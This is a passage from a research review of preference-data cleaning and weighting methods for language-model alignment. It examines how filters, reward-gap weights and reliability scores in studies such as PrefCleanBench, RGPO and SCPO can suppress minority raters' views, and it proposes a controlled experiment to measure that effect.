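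More noise always made the model worse, and the damage grew faster as noise increased. Adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, and did harm only when the labels were completely random. Gao and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the labels in common use are noisy, which would put some datasets close to the range where the win rate falls fastest. However, those estimates count a label as noisy if it differs from a reference judgment, such as an expert's, so they include honest disagreement.

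### Keeping only the clear comparisons

The best remedy in these experiments was to keep only the pairs on which the reward model was confident that one answer was better. This filter depends on the size of the difference between the two scores, not on which answer the rater chose. It did not help against labels reversed at random, because those are as common among clear comparisons as among close ones. When the mistakes were concentrated on close comparisons, requiring 80% confidence consistently improved results, even though it removed more than half of the data. Requiring 99% removed too much and hurt the model. The filter used the same scores that defined which answer was truly better, an advantage that no developer has.

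Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, got similar results with the original human labels in HH-RLHF. They trained a reward model on all the data, kept the pairs with the largest score differences, and trained a new reward model on those. GPT-4 then compared the final language model's answers with the ones that human raters had chosen. Llama-2-7B won 80% of these comparisons when the reward model was trained on all the data and 90% when it was trained on the 60% of pairs with the largest differences. Mistral-7B won 64% with all the data and 75% with the top half. Keeping still less of the data lowered performance, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning "a relatively simplified preference". *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that DPO learned more from 5,000 easy pairs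 than from 5,000 difficult ones, but also cites evidence that filtering out difficult pairs can hurt performance on tests of truthfulness.

A filter of this kind removes fewer dissenting labels than one that drops labels with a high loss. In the earlier example, 100 raters answer three questions and split 95 to 5, 80 to 20 and 60 to 40. Dropping the 100 labels with the highest loss removes all 65 dissenting labels. Dropping the 100 with the smallest score differences removes every label on the last question, 60 from the majority and 40 from dissenters, which leaves 25 dissenting labels. The dissenters' share of the data still falls from 22% to 12.5%. The filter also removes the most contested questions, so the model has to answer them using what it learned from questions on which raters mostly agreed.

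In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the filtered reward models' accuracy on held-out human labels stayed about the same, while their average confidence in those labels rose. The improvement therefore appeared in GPT-4's judgments but not in accuracy on the human labels. Errors in the human labels may be part of the reason, but the result is also what one would expect if filtering moved the model towards GPT-4's own preferences.

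### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Yeh and Li built PrefCleanBench to compare 13 cleaning methods. It covers four datasets, each with between 9,000 and 170,000 pairs labeled by raters or AI models. For every combination of method and dataset, they used DPO to train one Llama3-8B model on the cleaned data and another on the original data. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the answers, and GPT-4o compared the two models on 200 prompts.

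The best method removed a pair if more than half of six public reward models disagreed with its label. The table shows the average score under this and several other treatments.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Most of the committee disagrees: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of the committee disagrees: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
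| Whole committee disagrees: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Lowest reward gaps: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest reward gaps: flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing pairs by committee majority was the only one of the 13 methods that raised the average score on all four datasets. It also raised the score in 26 of 28 tests with other training algorithms and in 11 of 16 with other base models. These results are good evidence that cleaning can improve a model's general quality.

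Most of the other methods were less successful. Of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, 30 scored lower than the same dataset without cleaning. Three methods lowered the score on every dataset. One flipped the labels that GPT-4o disagreed with, and the other two were based on how much a prompt helps a model predict the answer. UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, gained the least from cleaning, and ten of the 13 methods lowered its score.

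Some of the results are hard to explain as the removal of errors. The pairs that the whole committee rejected are a subset of those that a majority rejected, and they should contain the clearest mistakes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the unanimously rejected pairs cut the score by about half, while removing the larger set raised it by a third. Yeh and Li report one score per setting, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs.

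Cleaning did better in GPT-4o's comparisons, partly because Yeh and Li counted ties in favor of the cleaned model. On UltraFeedback, removing the pairs with the lowest reward gaps produced a model that won or tied 68% of comparisons, although the average score fell.

Removing suspect pairs usually worked better than flipping them. Five methods came in both versions, and removal had the higher average score in 16 of the 20 comparisons. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any information about the products. Flipping the label doesn't fix a bad prompt, and some of the flagged labels were already correct. Removal also does less harm than flipping to a rater with an unusual view.

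The benchmark cannot measure how many correct labels a method removes, because nobody knows which labels are correct. Yeh and Li acknowledge this and warn that automated cleaning may "remove minority viewpoints".

### Keeping 3% of the data

The more recent *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) filters much more aggressively. Mistral-7B wrote 54,236 answers, and three copies of another language model scored them from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. The filter kept an answer as a good example if all three scores were at least 7, and as a bad example if all three were at most 4, after a small deduction for flaws in reasoning and a check that the scores were close together. Only 1,871 answers (3.45%) passed.

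Training on those answers beat several standard methods that used 10,000 or more examples. On prompts from outside the training data, GPT-4o rated the resulting model better than one trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO, in 50.5% of comparisons and worse in 26.5%. Claude Opus 4.7's ratings were similar on a separate set of prompts. The model also followed 57.3% of the instructions in a test scored automatically by fixed rules, up from 52.7% before training, so the gain did not depend only on the judges' ratings. Training on 1,871 randomly selected answers raised the figure only to 52.8%. The method helped a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, less, and its score on a general conversation benchmark did not improve.

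No human rater took part in the filtering, and the three evaluators' scores mostly diverge when an answer does well on one criterion and badly on another. An answer that scored 9 for helpfulness, 9 for accuracy and 5 for conciseness would qualify as neither a good nor a bad example. People differ on whether a thorough answer is worth its length, so this filter tends to remove the examples that would have exposed the model to both views.

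### Downweighting "minority samples"

*When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats minority preferences as a problem for training image-generation models. It defines "minority samples" as labels that depart from the consensus, including both careless mistakes and "valid but niche preferences" that come from culture, style or personal taste. Its method, Adaptive-DPO, is designed to reduce the influence of both.

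The method saves several versions of the model during training and uses them to calculate two quantities for each label. The first, c, is 1 minus the average probability that these versions give to the label, after some rescaling. The second, s, is the variance of their reward gaps, which is large when the versions differ about how strongly to prefer one image. The weight is

weight = 1 / (1 + k × s × c)

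where k is 10 for the smaller of the two image models in the experiments and 1 for the larger. The paper calls the two quantities "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but the "annotators" are saved versions of one model, and neither quantity uses information about the people who gave the labels.

When k = 10, a label with c = 0.9 has a weight of 0.53 if s = 0.1 and 0.18 if s = 0.5. Because the formula multiplies c and s, a label that every version rejects to exactly the same degree has s = 0 and keeps its full weight. The method can therefore preserve some consistent dissent. This seems accidental, because according to the paper a large value of either quantity should be enough to mark a label as a minority sample. A second part of the method, which requires a wider reward gap on labels that look like the majority's, made little difference in the experiments.

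In one of the paper's examples, the researchers asked 25 people to compare two illustrations of a girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen preferred the left image and seven preferred the right one, which the dataset had recorded as the preferred image. Adaptive-DPO is meant to give that label less weight, even though more than a quarter of the people agreed with it.

Zhang and colleagues first tested Adaptive-DPO by reversing preference labels at random. Under ordinary DPO, reversing 20% of the labels lowered the ImageReward score, an automatic rating of image quality, from 0.16 to 0.00 and erased about half of the gain from training. Adaptive-DPO scored 0.34 on the same data. With no labels reversed, it scored 0.43, compared with 0.16 for ordinary DPO, so it probably also reduced the effect of some real errors. But randomly reversed labels don't represent niche tastes, and the researchers say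 that the two have different distributions. Their main comparisons used the original labels, but the images were still rated by the same four automatic scorers. None of the tests measured how well the model served people with unusual tastes.

### Weighting pairs by how far raters agree

Researchers can measure disagreement more directly when several people have labeled each pair. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use such data in a method called RGPO. It first applies the Dawid-Skene model to estimate each rater's reliability and the "true" result of each comparison, which can be a win for either answer or a tie. It drops the ties. For the remaining pairs, it counts the votes in proportion to each rater's reliability, leaving out raters who had no preference. If p is the share of this weighted vote that went to one answer,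 then

agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(agreement / λ))

where tanh is a curve that levels off at 1, and λ is 1 by default. With equally reliable raters, the weights are as follows.

| Vote | Agreement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4–1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3–2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Even split | 0.00 | 0.50 |

These weights do not reduce the minority's influence the way loss-based weights do. RGPO merges the votes into one label before it applies the weight, so the two dissenters in a 3–2 vote have already been outvoted. The lower weight then makes the pair push the model towards the majority's answer only 58% as strongly as a unanimous pair would.

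Contested pairs lose much more influence when RGPO classes them as ties than when it reduces their weight. A contested pair that stays in the data has at least 57% of the weight of a unanimous one, while a pair classed as a tie has no influence. Simple voting classed 12% of the comparisons in MultiPref as ties, and RGPO classed 29%. In HelpSteer2 the share rose from 12% to 32%. RGPO therefore trained on 19% fewer MultiPref pairs and 23% fewer HelpSteer2 pairs than simple voting would have kept. Huang and colleagues describe the extra ties as ambiguous and noisy samples, though some may come from groups with different tastes. RGPO also shortened each pass through the MultiPref data by about 19%. The paper attributes this to better supervision, but the smaller number of pairs would explain nearly all of it.

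The step that estimates labels and ties also produced most of the improvement in quality. The table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B on two benchmarks that compare a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures correct for the advantage of longer answers.

| Training on MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with simple voting | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
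| Estimated labels and ties only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both (full RGPO) | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| DPO without low-confidence labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |

Huang and colleagues also tried steeper weights, using the agreement figure itself as the weight, which would cut the weight of a 3–2 pair to 0.03. The AlpacaEval 2 result fell back to 35.5%, no better than ordinary DPO. They attribute this to a weaker training signal overall.

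The filter in the last row of the table may be less risky, because it keeps the annotations of raters who dissent with confidence. Raters in MultiPref recorded how confident they were, and the researchers removed the 4% of annotations marked as unsure or as guesses. This achieved about half of RGPO's improvement on Arena-Hard, though less on AlpacaEval 2.

RGPO's reliability scores measure individual raters less well than the name suggests. Most MultiPref raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and Huang and colleagues found that most of those below 0.4 had labeled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. The only two raters who speak a rare language could score low for the same reason, without having made any mistakes. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so the researchers treated everyone listed first in the records as one rater, everyone listed second as another, and so on. On that dataset,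 the method therefore cannot recognize a person who consistently dissents.

### How an average can rise while a minority loses

Nearly all of these experiments used a language model or reward model as the judge. Such a judge usually favors one answer in each pair, most often the one the majority prefers. In the running example, 80% of people prefer A and 20% prefer B. Suppose B's score is 0 and A's is 1.39, as in a reward model fitted to everyone's labels. With β at 1, a model trained on all the labels writes A 80% of the time. If a filter removes every label for B before training, the model always writes A.

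| Measure | All labels | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from the judge | 1.11 | 1.39 |
| Majority users who get the answer they prefer | 80% | 100% |
| Minority users who get the answer they prefer | 20% | 0% |
| All users who get the answer they prefer | 68% | 80% |

The judge rates the filtered model higher because the minority's answer has disappeared. In a direct comparison, the filtered model would win 20% of the time and tie the other 80%.

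Replacing the judge with a representative sample of people would not solve this, because the average for all users rises too. Adding a second judge would not help either if both tend to choose what the majority prefers. Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o against human judgments on 50 examples and found strong agreement, but a judge that always chose the majority's preference would also agree with most people. The harm appears only in the third row of the table, and filling in that row requires knowing which users or raters belong to the minority.

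The loss is even harder to see when few prompts raise the disputed question. If 5% do, about ten of the 200 prompts in PrefCleanBench's comparisons would raise it. The minority's loss would lower the average for all users by 0.2 percentage points, and the majority's gain would raise it by 0.8.

Harm to rare contexts is easier to detect, because researchers can sort prompts by topic without knowing anything about the raters. Yao and colleagues did this with their conversation benchmark. Their filter raised Mistral-7B's average score from 7.41 to 7.50 out of 10, but its math score fell from 6.45 to 5.70, a drop that the average alone would not have revealed. They suggest that math prompts were already scarce and the filter may have made them scarcer, or that the conciseness evaluator penalized long derivations. The math score rests on only ten questions, and DPO and SimPO both lowered it by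 more.

### What happens when results are split by group

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) reported results by group in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, though for classifiers instead of preference models. They measured calibration, which is how well a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. In one experiment, they turned a standard set of small photographs into a two-class task and inverted some of the images to create a 70% majority and a 30% minority. They then added label errors and trained classifiers with three methods designed to handle such errors.

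Calibration for the majority held steady until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but calibration for the minority was sensitive even at low error rates. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind are more effective for larger groups. Every image had one correct label, so these disparities arose without any difference in values between the groups. In preference data, a minority could face the same disadvantage and also have its sincere labels treated as errors.

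Leaving the errors in place also carries risks for a minority. In separate experiments on census, credit and online-comment data, without noise-aware training, randomly reversing some of the training labels changed calibration more for the smallest group than for the largest. An error rate of 5% was enough to have a marked effect. A small group has fewer correct labels to make up for the wrong ones, which is a good reason to clean its data carefully.

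Adebayo and colleagues also tried cleaning labels to improve a particular group's results. They estimated how much each training label affected the group's calibration on a test set, and examined the labels with the largest effect first. Among the top 50, this method found 10% to 40% more of the reversed labels than other approaches, while ranking labels by loss worked poorly. In a further test, they flipped the top-ranked fifth of the labels and trained the model a little longer. Calibration improved for every group, and most for the smallest.

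## Training experiments that record who the raters are

A few training experiments use data that records raters' gender, politics, ethnicity or country, which lets researchers compare groups. Most use a language model to judge the results, so they show how different raters' labels affect a model but not which raters benefit.

### Five ways of handling disagreement

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers from a language model without safety filters. All the prompts concerned gender, and some came from collections designed to provoke harmful or biased answers. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three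 raters per answer.

Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, but that figure counts any difference on a five-point scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people choosing at random would differ 96% of the time.

Some of the disagreement followed group lines. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and 21% lower odds of giving a higher rating for stereotypical bias. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of rating an answer as more emotionally aware, and Black raters had 44% higher odds than White raters. For sensitivity, the same two comparisons gave 28% and 58% higher odds. These differences are modest when converted to probabilities. If a woman has a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, a man with 18% lower odds has a 45% chance. People in the same group also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement,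 agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44.

Ali and colleagues then turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets, using a different method of handling disagreement between raters for each. They used DPO to train seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each set. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in this score from before DPO. The label counts follow from the numbers of raters and answers, and the last count also depends on the overall rate of disagreement.

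| Training set | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater for each answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full consensus | about 260 answers | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 / 0.158 = 1.53). Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting and consensus filtering "suppress minority perspectives and weaken alignment".

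The amount of data could explain the whole difference between training on all ratings and training on majority votes. When one rater is taken per answer, a view that 20% of raters hold still supplies about 20% of the labels. If losing minority views were the problem, this training set should have done better than majority voting, but it did slightly worse. It had the same mix of views as the full set but a third of the labels, and it reduced toxicity by 0.096 less. That gap is larger than the 0.084 between all ratings and majority voting. Ali and colleagues gave each group the same number of ratings when they compared demographic groups, but they did not equalize the number of labels across the five training sets.

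Averaging also did nearly as well as keeping every rating, although it hides dissent. Ratings of 1, 1 and 4 have the same average as three ratings of 2. Averaging may have done better than majority voting because it smooths out noise. With three raters and five options, a majority vote often has no winner, and the researchers broke ties at random. On those answers, majority voting amounts to picking one rater, which may be why it had similar results to the method that always picks one rater. The experiment was therefore a weak test of what majority voting does to minorities.

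A model can also become less toxic without serving minority raters better. Two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 answers and agreed with them 85% of the time, but no group of raters judged the trained models. This matters in another of the paper's experiments, where Ali and colleagues trained separate models on ratings from different groups. GPT-4o-mini scored models trained on liberal raters' feedback 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservative raters' feedback, and models trained on White raters' feedback 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' feedback. Ali and colleagues call these differences improvements. But conservative and Black raters had been more likely to find the original answers emotionally aware, so they may have a different idea of emotional awareness. GPT-4o-mini's scoring may simply be closer to liberal and White raters'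 idea of it.

Even the "all ratings" set had already been filtered for quality. All five training sets exclude the roughly one quarter of recruits who failed attention checks, finished too quickly or gave suspiciously uniform ratings.

### Downweighting dissent within a country

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tests a weighting rule more directly. The researchers trained separate reward models on PRISM data for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and Britain, whose views they treat as the majority's. In each country they set aside about 15% of the raters for testing, so each model was tested on the choices of people whose data it had not been trained on.

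Their method, SCPO, compares each local label with a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data:

1. Keep a pair only if the global model gives the local rater's label a probability below a threshold, τ. At the default of 0.5, this drops every pair on which the rater and the global model agree.
2. Weight each remaining pair by

   weight = min(e^(gap/β), 1)

   where the gap is the global model's score for the answer the rater chose, minus its score for the other. This β sets how sharply the weight falls and has no connection with the β in DPO.

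With β at 1, a label with a gap of −0.1 has a weight of 0.90, one with a gap of −1.39 has 0.25, and one with a gap of −4 has 0.02. In the running example, Dr. DPO also gives a minority label 0.25 times the weight of a majority label. But here the global model stays fixed, so the weights cannot keep shrinking from one refit to the next.

Oh and colleagues argue that a small disagreement probably reflects a subtle cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to be an error. The table shows their results for a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, averaged over the seven countries. Each figure is the share of test pairs on which the model ranked the answers as the local rater did. The last column can be calculated from the other two, because the global model's accuracy shows how many pairs of each kind there are.

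| Training | All pairs | Pairs where rater and global model disagree | Pairs where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model, no local training | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| All local pairs, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% | 87% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 92% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 36% |
| Filter and weights, default settings | 62.7% | 40.6% | 78% |
| Filter and weights, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% | 88% |
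| Reversed weights, strong dissent counts more | 56.6% | 46.7% | 64% |

The clearest comparison is between the "equal weights" and "weights only" conditions, which use the same raters and pairs. Applying the weighting rule reduced accuracy on dissenting pairs by a third, from 27.4% to 18.2%. It also lowered accuracy on all pairs by one percentage point, so the average local rater did not gain either. Overall accuracy rose by 3 points in South Africa but fell by about 4 in both New Zealand and Mexico.

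The weights helped much more after filtering. A model trained only on contradictions contradicted the global model too often and was right less than half the time. Giving less weight to the strongest contradictions mostly corrected this.

With tuned settings, the full method beats equal weights by only 1.3 points. That figure may overstate the advantage, because the trials that favored those settings used the same test pairs. At the default settings, the largest gain was 6.7 points, in Mexico. Judging by the percentages, the test set there had about 122 pairs, so the gain is about eight pairs. With a larger reward model, Tülu 3, local training made almost no difference. Accuracy was 62.6% for the global model, 62.9% with equal weights and 63.0% with weights only.

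Oh and colleagues also tested whether the filter helps just by shrinking the dataset, which was not checked in the toxicity experiment. With weighting on, training on the 58% of pairs that the filter selected gave 63.7% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for a random selection of the same size. The choice of pairs therefore mattered, and keeping more of the dissenting ones helped.

Changing the strength of the weights shows a trade-off. These results use the filter with τ = 0.7. The second column shows the formula's result for a label with a gap of −1.39.

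| β | Weight of that label | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on dissenting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 60.3% | 18.6% |
| 1.1 | 0.28 | 63.8% | 31.2% |
| 4 | 0.71 | 60.6% | 37.9% |

Strong downweighting did badly on both measures. Very mild downweighting was best for dissenting pairs but reduced overall accuracy. New Zealand was an exception, with its highest overall accuracy at β = 4, so a single setting for every country would have lowered accuracy for its raters.

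A second evaluation used the GlobalOpinionQA surveys. In four countries, the similarity between the model's scores and people's survey answers rose from 83.0% to 89.7%. The evaluation compared SCPO with the global model and another method, but not with equal-weight training on local data, so the improvement may have come from the local data alone. SCPO had also already done well on PRISM in these four countries.

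### What the strongest dissent contains

Oh and colleagues do not treat high accuracy on dissenting pairs as a goal in itself, because it could mean that a model has learned extreme or biased views. Some of their examples support this concern. One of the most divergent answers, about how many slices a cheesecake makes, ended in a run of computer code.

Others look less like errors. One of the most divergent answers described New Zealand's National Party as a party for white, middle-aged people. The paper lists this as an unwarranted opinion, but a rater might have sincerely preferred it to a more neutral reply.

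The global model can also be wrong. A Canadian asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese, and preferred an encouraging answer over one in which the language model claimed to be 58 and fascinated by Japan. The global model scored the second answer 6.25 higher. With β at 1, the Canadian's label would have a weight of 0.002.

The weights also ignore how strongly raters feel, so a nearly indifferent rater can have more influence than one with a clear preference. A South African rater gave 85 out of 100 to an answer stating how many countries have the death penalty and 30 to one that called the number hard to give, and that label has a weight of 0.34. A Chilean rater gave 94 and 93 to two answers about cheating in exams, and that label has a weight of 0.5.

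The accuracy figures suggest that at least some of the dissent was not random error. The model trained with equal weights disagreed with the global model on 27% of the pairs where unseen local raters had also disagreed with it, but on only 13% of the other pairs. Random errors in the training labels would not help a model predict where other people will dissent. Part of the difference may arise because both raters and models disagree with the global model more often when two answers have similar scores.

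SCPO protects a country's distinct preferences, but not those of a minority within that country. Suppose most Chileans disagree with the global model about a prompt and a few agree with it. The filter removes the labels of the few. If the few are instead the ones who disagree, their labels pass the filter but lose weight in proportion to how unlikely they are under the global model.

### Weights based on who the rater is

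Some methods weight raters by their background without trying to judge their labels. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) adapted the lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. Their lottery draws panels of 145 PRISM raters, each panel matching the US adult population on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. One version trains on a single panel. Another keeps all the raters and weights each by their chance of selection, which gives more influence to people whose characteristics are rare in the pool.

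GPT-5.2 ranked the resulting models' answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. The model trained with weights won 52% of comparisons against the model trained on the ordinary PRISM data, and the single-panel model won 62%. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted objective equals the average over all possible panels, so representativeness does not explain the single-panel model's larger gain. This particular panel may have done well by chance. It also supplied a tenth of the data, so its model was trained on each pair about ten times as often, but shortening that training did not change the ranking.

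The 52% result also combines two changes, because the weighted version both counts raters equally, however many comparisons they made, and adjusts for their backgrounds. Since the principles came from a public vote, following them more closely does not show that small groups prefer the model's answers.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), weights that adapted during training gave the worst-off group better scores than simple averaging did. *APPA* (2026) uses similar measures, which average each group's score over all test questions before identifying the lowest-scoring group. This average can hide a loss on the few questions where the group differs from everyone else. Both studies weight whole groups, so neither tests a rule that picks out suspicious labels.

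### Evidence from classifiers

Research on text classifiers has gone further in separating errors from group differences. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of 500 items received five labels. Some labels were random, and on a chosen share of items the two groups held opposite views. As that share grew, majority voting, Dawid-Skene and MACE recovered fewer of the minority's true labels but remained accurate for the majority.

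Ivey and colleagues' own model assumes one true label for each group, so it measures raters' reliability against the views of their own group. It recovered most of the true labels for both groups. Its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the raters' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE. It was still less accurate for the minority, mainly because of a lack of data. With five raters per item and a 20% minority, about a third of items have no minority rater. In a test on real data that included raters' demographics, classifiers trained on the model's labels significantly outperformed those trained on labels from the traditional methods.

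*A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) also found that modeling disagreement between groups reduced a performance gap between them, even though fairness was not a training objective. These studies suggest that group information can reduce the conflict between removing noise and keeping minority views. However, classifying a post is simpler than writing an answer, and a classifier can predict a separate label for each group.

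Some studies define the minority for each item as the raters who were outvoted. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), three classifiers trained to recognize hateful and offensive posts matched the majority's label on about 70% of disputed posts. The dataset does not record the raters' demographics, so the result cannot show whether the same kinds of people were outvoted each time.

### The missing experiment

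No published study appears to have compared preference training with and without a quality rule, kept the amount of data equal, and asked each group of raters to judge the results. Oh and colleagues come closest, but they tested reward models on existing labels, and no majority and minority competed within the same training set.

A decisive experiment would need several versions of one dataset in which each rater's group is known. Suppose the majority supplies 800 labels and the minority 200, and a quality rule removes 100 labels from each group.

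| Training set | Majority labels | Minority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 800 | 200 |
| Random removal | 640 | 160 |
| Random removal, matched by group | 700 | 100 |
| Quality rule | 700 | 100 |

The last three sets all have 800 labels, so differences between them cannot come from the amount of data. Comparing the two random sets shows what the minority loses from having a smaller share of the labels. Comparing the quality rule with matched random removal shows how much it matters which labels the rule removes. For a rule that assigns weights instead of removing labels, researchers could shuffle the weights among all raters in one run and only within each group in another. They could also train a model on the minority's labels alone to measure how much the group loses by being outvoted before any rule applies.

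All the models should train for the same number of steps, and each version needs several runs to show how much results vary by chance. The penalty for drifting from the starting model must also be strong enough that the minority's answer survives under equal weights. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) uses a similar design for cyberbullying classifiers, comparing models that differ only in their training target and repeating the comparison on data that records annotators' demographics.

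Researchers would also need to know how many errors the rule catches. They could reverse a known share of labels at random and ask the original raters to reconsider a sample of the labels the rule removed. A label the rater confirms probably reflects a real preference, though some raters may repeat a misunderstanding.

New members of each group should then compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The test should concentrate on prompts where other raters have already shown that the groups differ. Suppose minority raters prefer one of two models 55% of the time on such prompts. Detecting this with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 780 independent comparisons from that group. If contested prompts made up only 5% of the test and the minority raters were evenly split on the rest, their overall preference would be 50.25%, and detecting it would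 take about 310,000 comparisons.

Suitable data for the training may already exist. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by annotators in five countries. New raters would be needed to judge the trained models. If minority raters preferred the model trained with the quality rule to the one trained after matched random removal, the rule would have removed more error than sincere dissent from their labels. If they preferred the random-removal model while majority raters preferred the quality-rule model, the rule would have made the model better for the majority and worse for the minority.

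## Audits of whose labels quality filters remove

Researchers can audit a quality filter without training a model, by checking whose labels it removes. They need to know which raters were careless, but dataset makers usually delete those raters' answers before publication. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets for *Balancing Quality and Variation* and found only two that still contained the answers of known spammers.

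One dataset, DICES-350, contains ratings of possibly harmful language. Its 123 raters, 19 of them spammers, each labeled the same 350 items on a three-point scale. The other is a survey in which 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their working lives on a seven-point scale. Neither dataset contains preference pairs, but the filters in the audit require only a record of who gave which answer.

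The list of spammers may include a few sincere people with unusual opinions, because the dataset makers identified spammers from attention checks, metadata and the answers themselves.

### How three scores rank raters

The audit covered three common reliability scores. For each one, Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters and removed them from the bottom up.

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, assumes that every item has one true answer. On each item a rater either gives that answer, with probability θ, or spams, which means picking from a personal set of habitual answers. The chance of seeing a particular answer is

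θ × (1 if it is the true answer, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ) × (how often the rater gives it when spamming)

MACE gives a competence score, θ, of about 0.4 to a rater who holds a minority view on 30% of two-option items and dissents equally often in either direction. It attributes the dissent to random spamming, which would match the "true" answer half the time, so a 30% dissent rate implies a 60% spamming rate. Someone who guesses on 60% of all items gets the same score.

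CrowdTruth scores each rater by multiplying two measures of agreement. One compares the rater's answers with the combined answers of everyone else, and the other with the answers of each other rater separately. Disagreement counts for less on ambiguous items, and agreement with a high-scoring rater counts for more. Because the scores depend on one another, the method recalculates them until they stabilize.

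That feedback heavily penalizes a consistent minority. If 100 raters split 80 to 20 on every item, with the same 20 always dissenting, the first round gives majority raters a score of about 0.77 and dissenters 0.04. In the next round, the dissenters' agreement with each other hardly counts, and the scores become 0.96 and 0.003. The allowance for ambiguity does not help the dissenters, because every item is equally ambiguous.

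Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A rater's score is their average kappa across all pairings with other raters.

### What happens as the cut-off rises

Keeping every rater is the correct decision for the 104 of 123 DICES raters and 167 of 207 crowdworkers who are genuine. Removing a spammer adds one correct decision, and removing a genuine rater subtracts one. A filter therefore makes more correct decisions than keeping everyone only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

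On the worker survey, none of the three scores achieved this at any cut-off. On DICES, MACE and kappa did so when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and were most accurate at 2% to 4%, or two to five people. CrowdTruth soon did worse than no filter.

Fleisig and colleagues conclude that removing less than 5% of raters is best. On DICES that means six people at most, so even a perfect filter would leave 13 of the 19 spammers in the data. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other evidence, such as the time a rater spends on each item and test questions with known answers.

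Heavier filtering distorted the data. The researchers compared each item's average label among the remaining raters with its average among all genuine raters. In the worker survey, the difference barely changed until the filters had removed 5% of raters, then grew. On DICES, it grew fastest under CrowdTruth. The filters also tended to narrow the range of answers on each item. Removing raters at random did not, so the smaller number of raters cannot explain the loss of variety.

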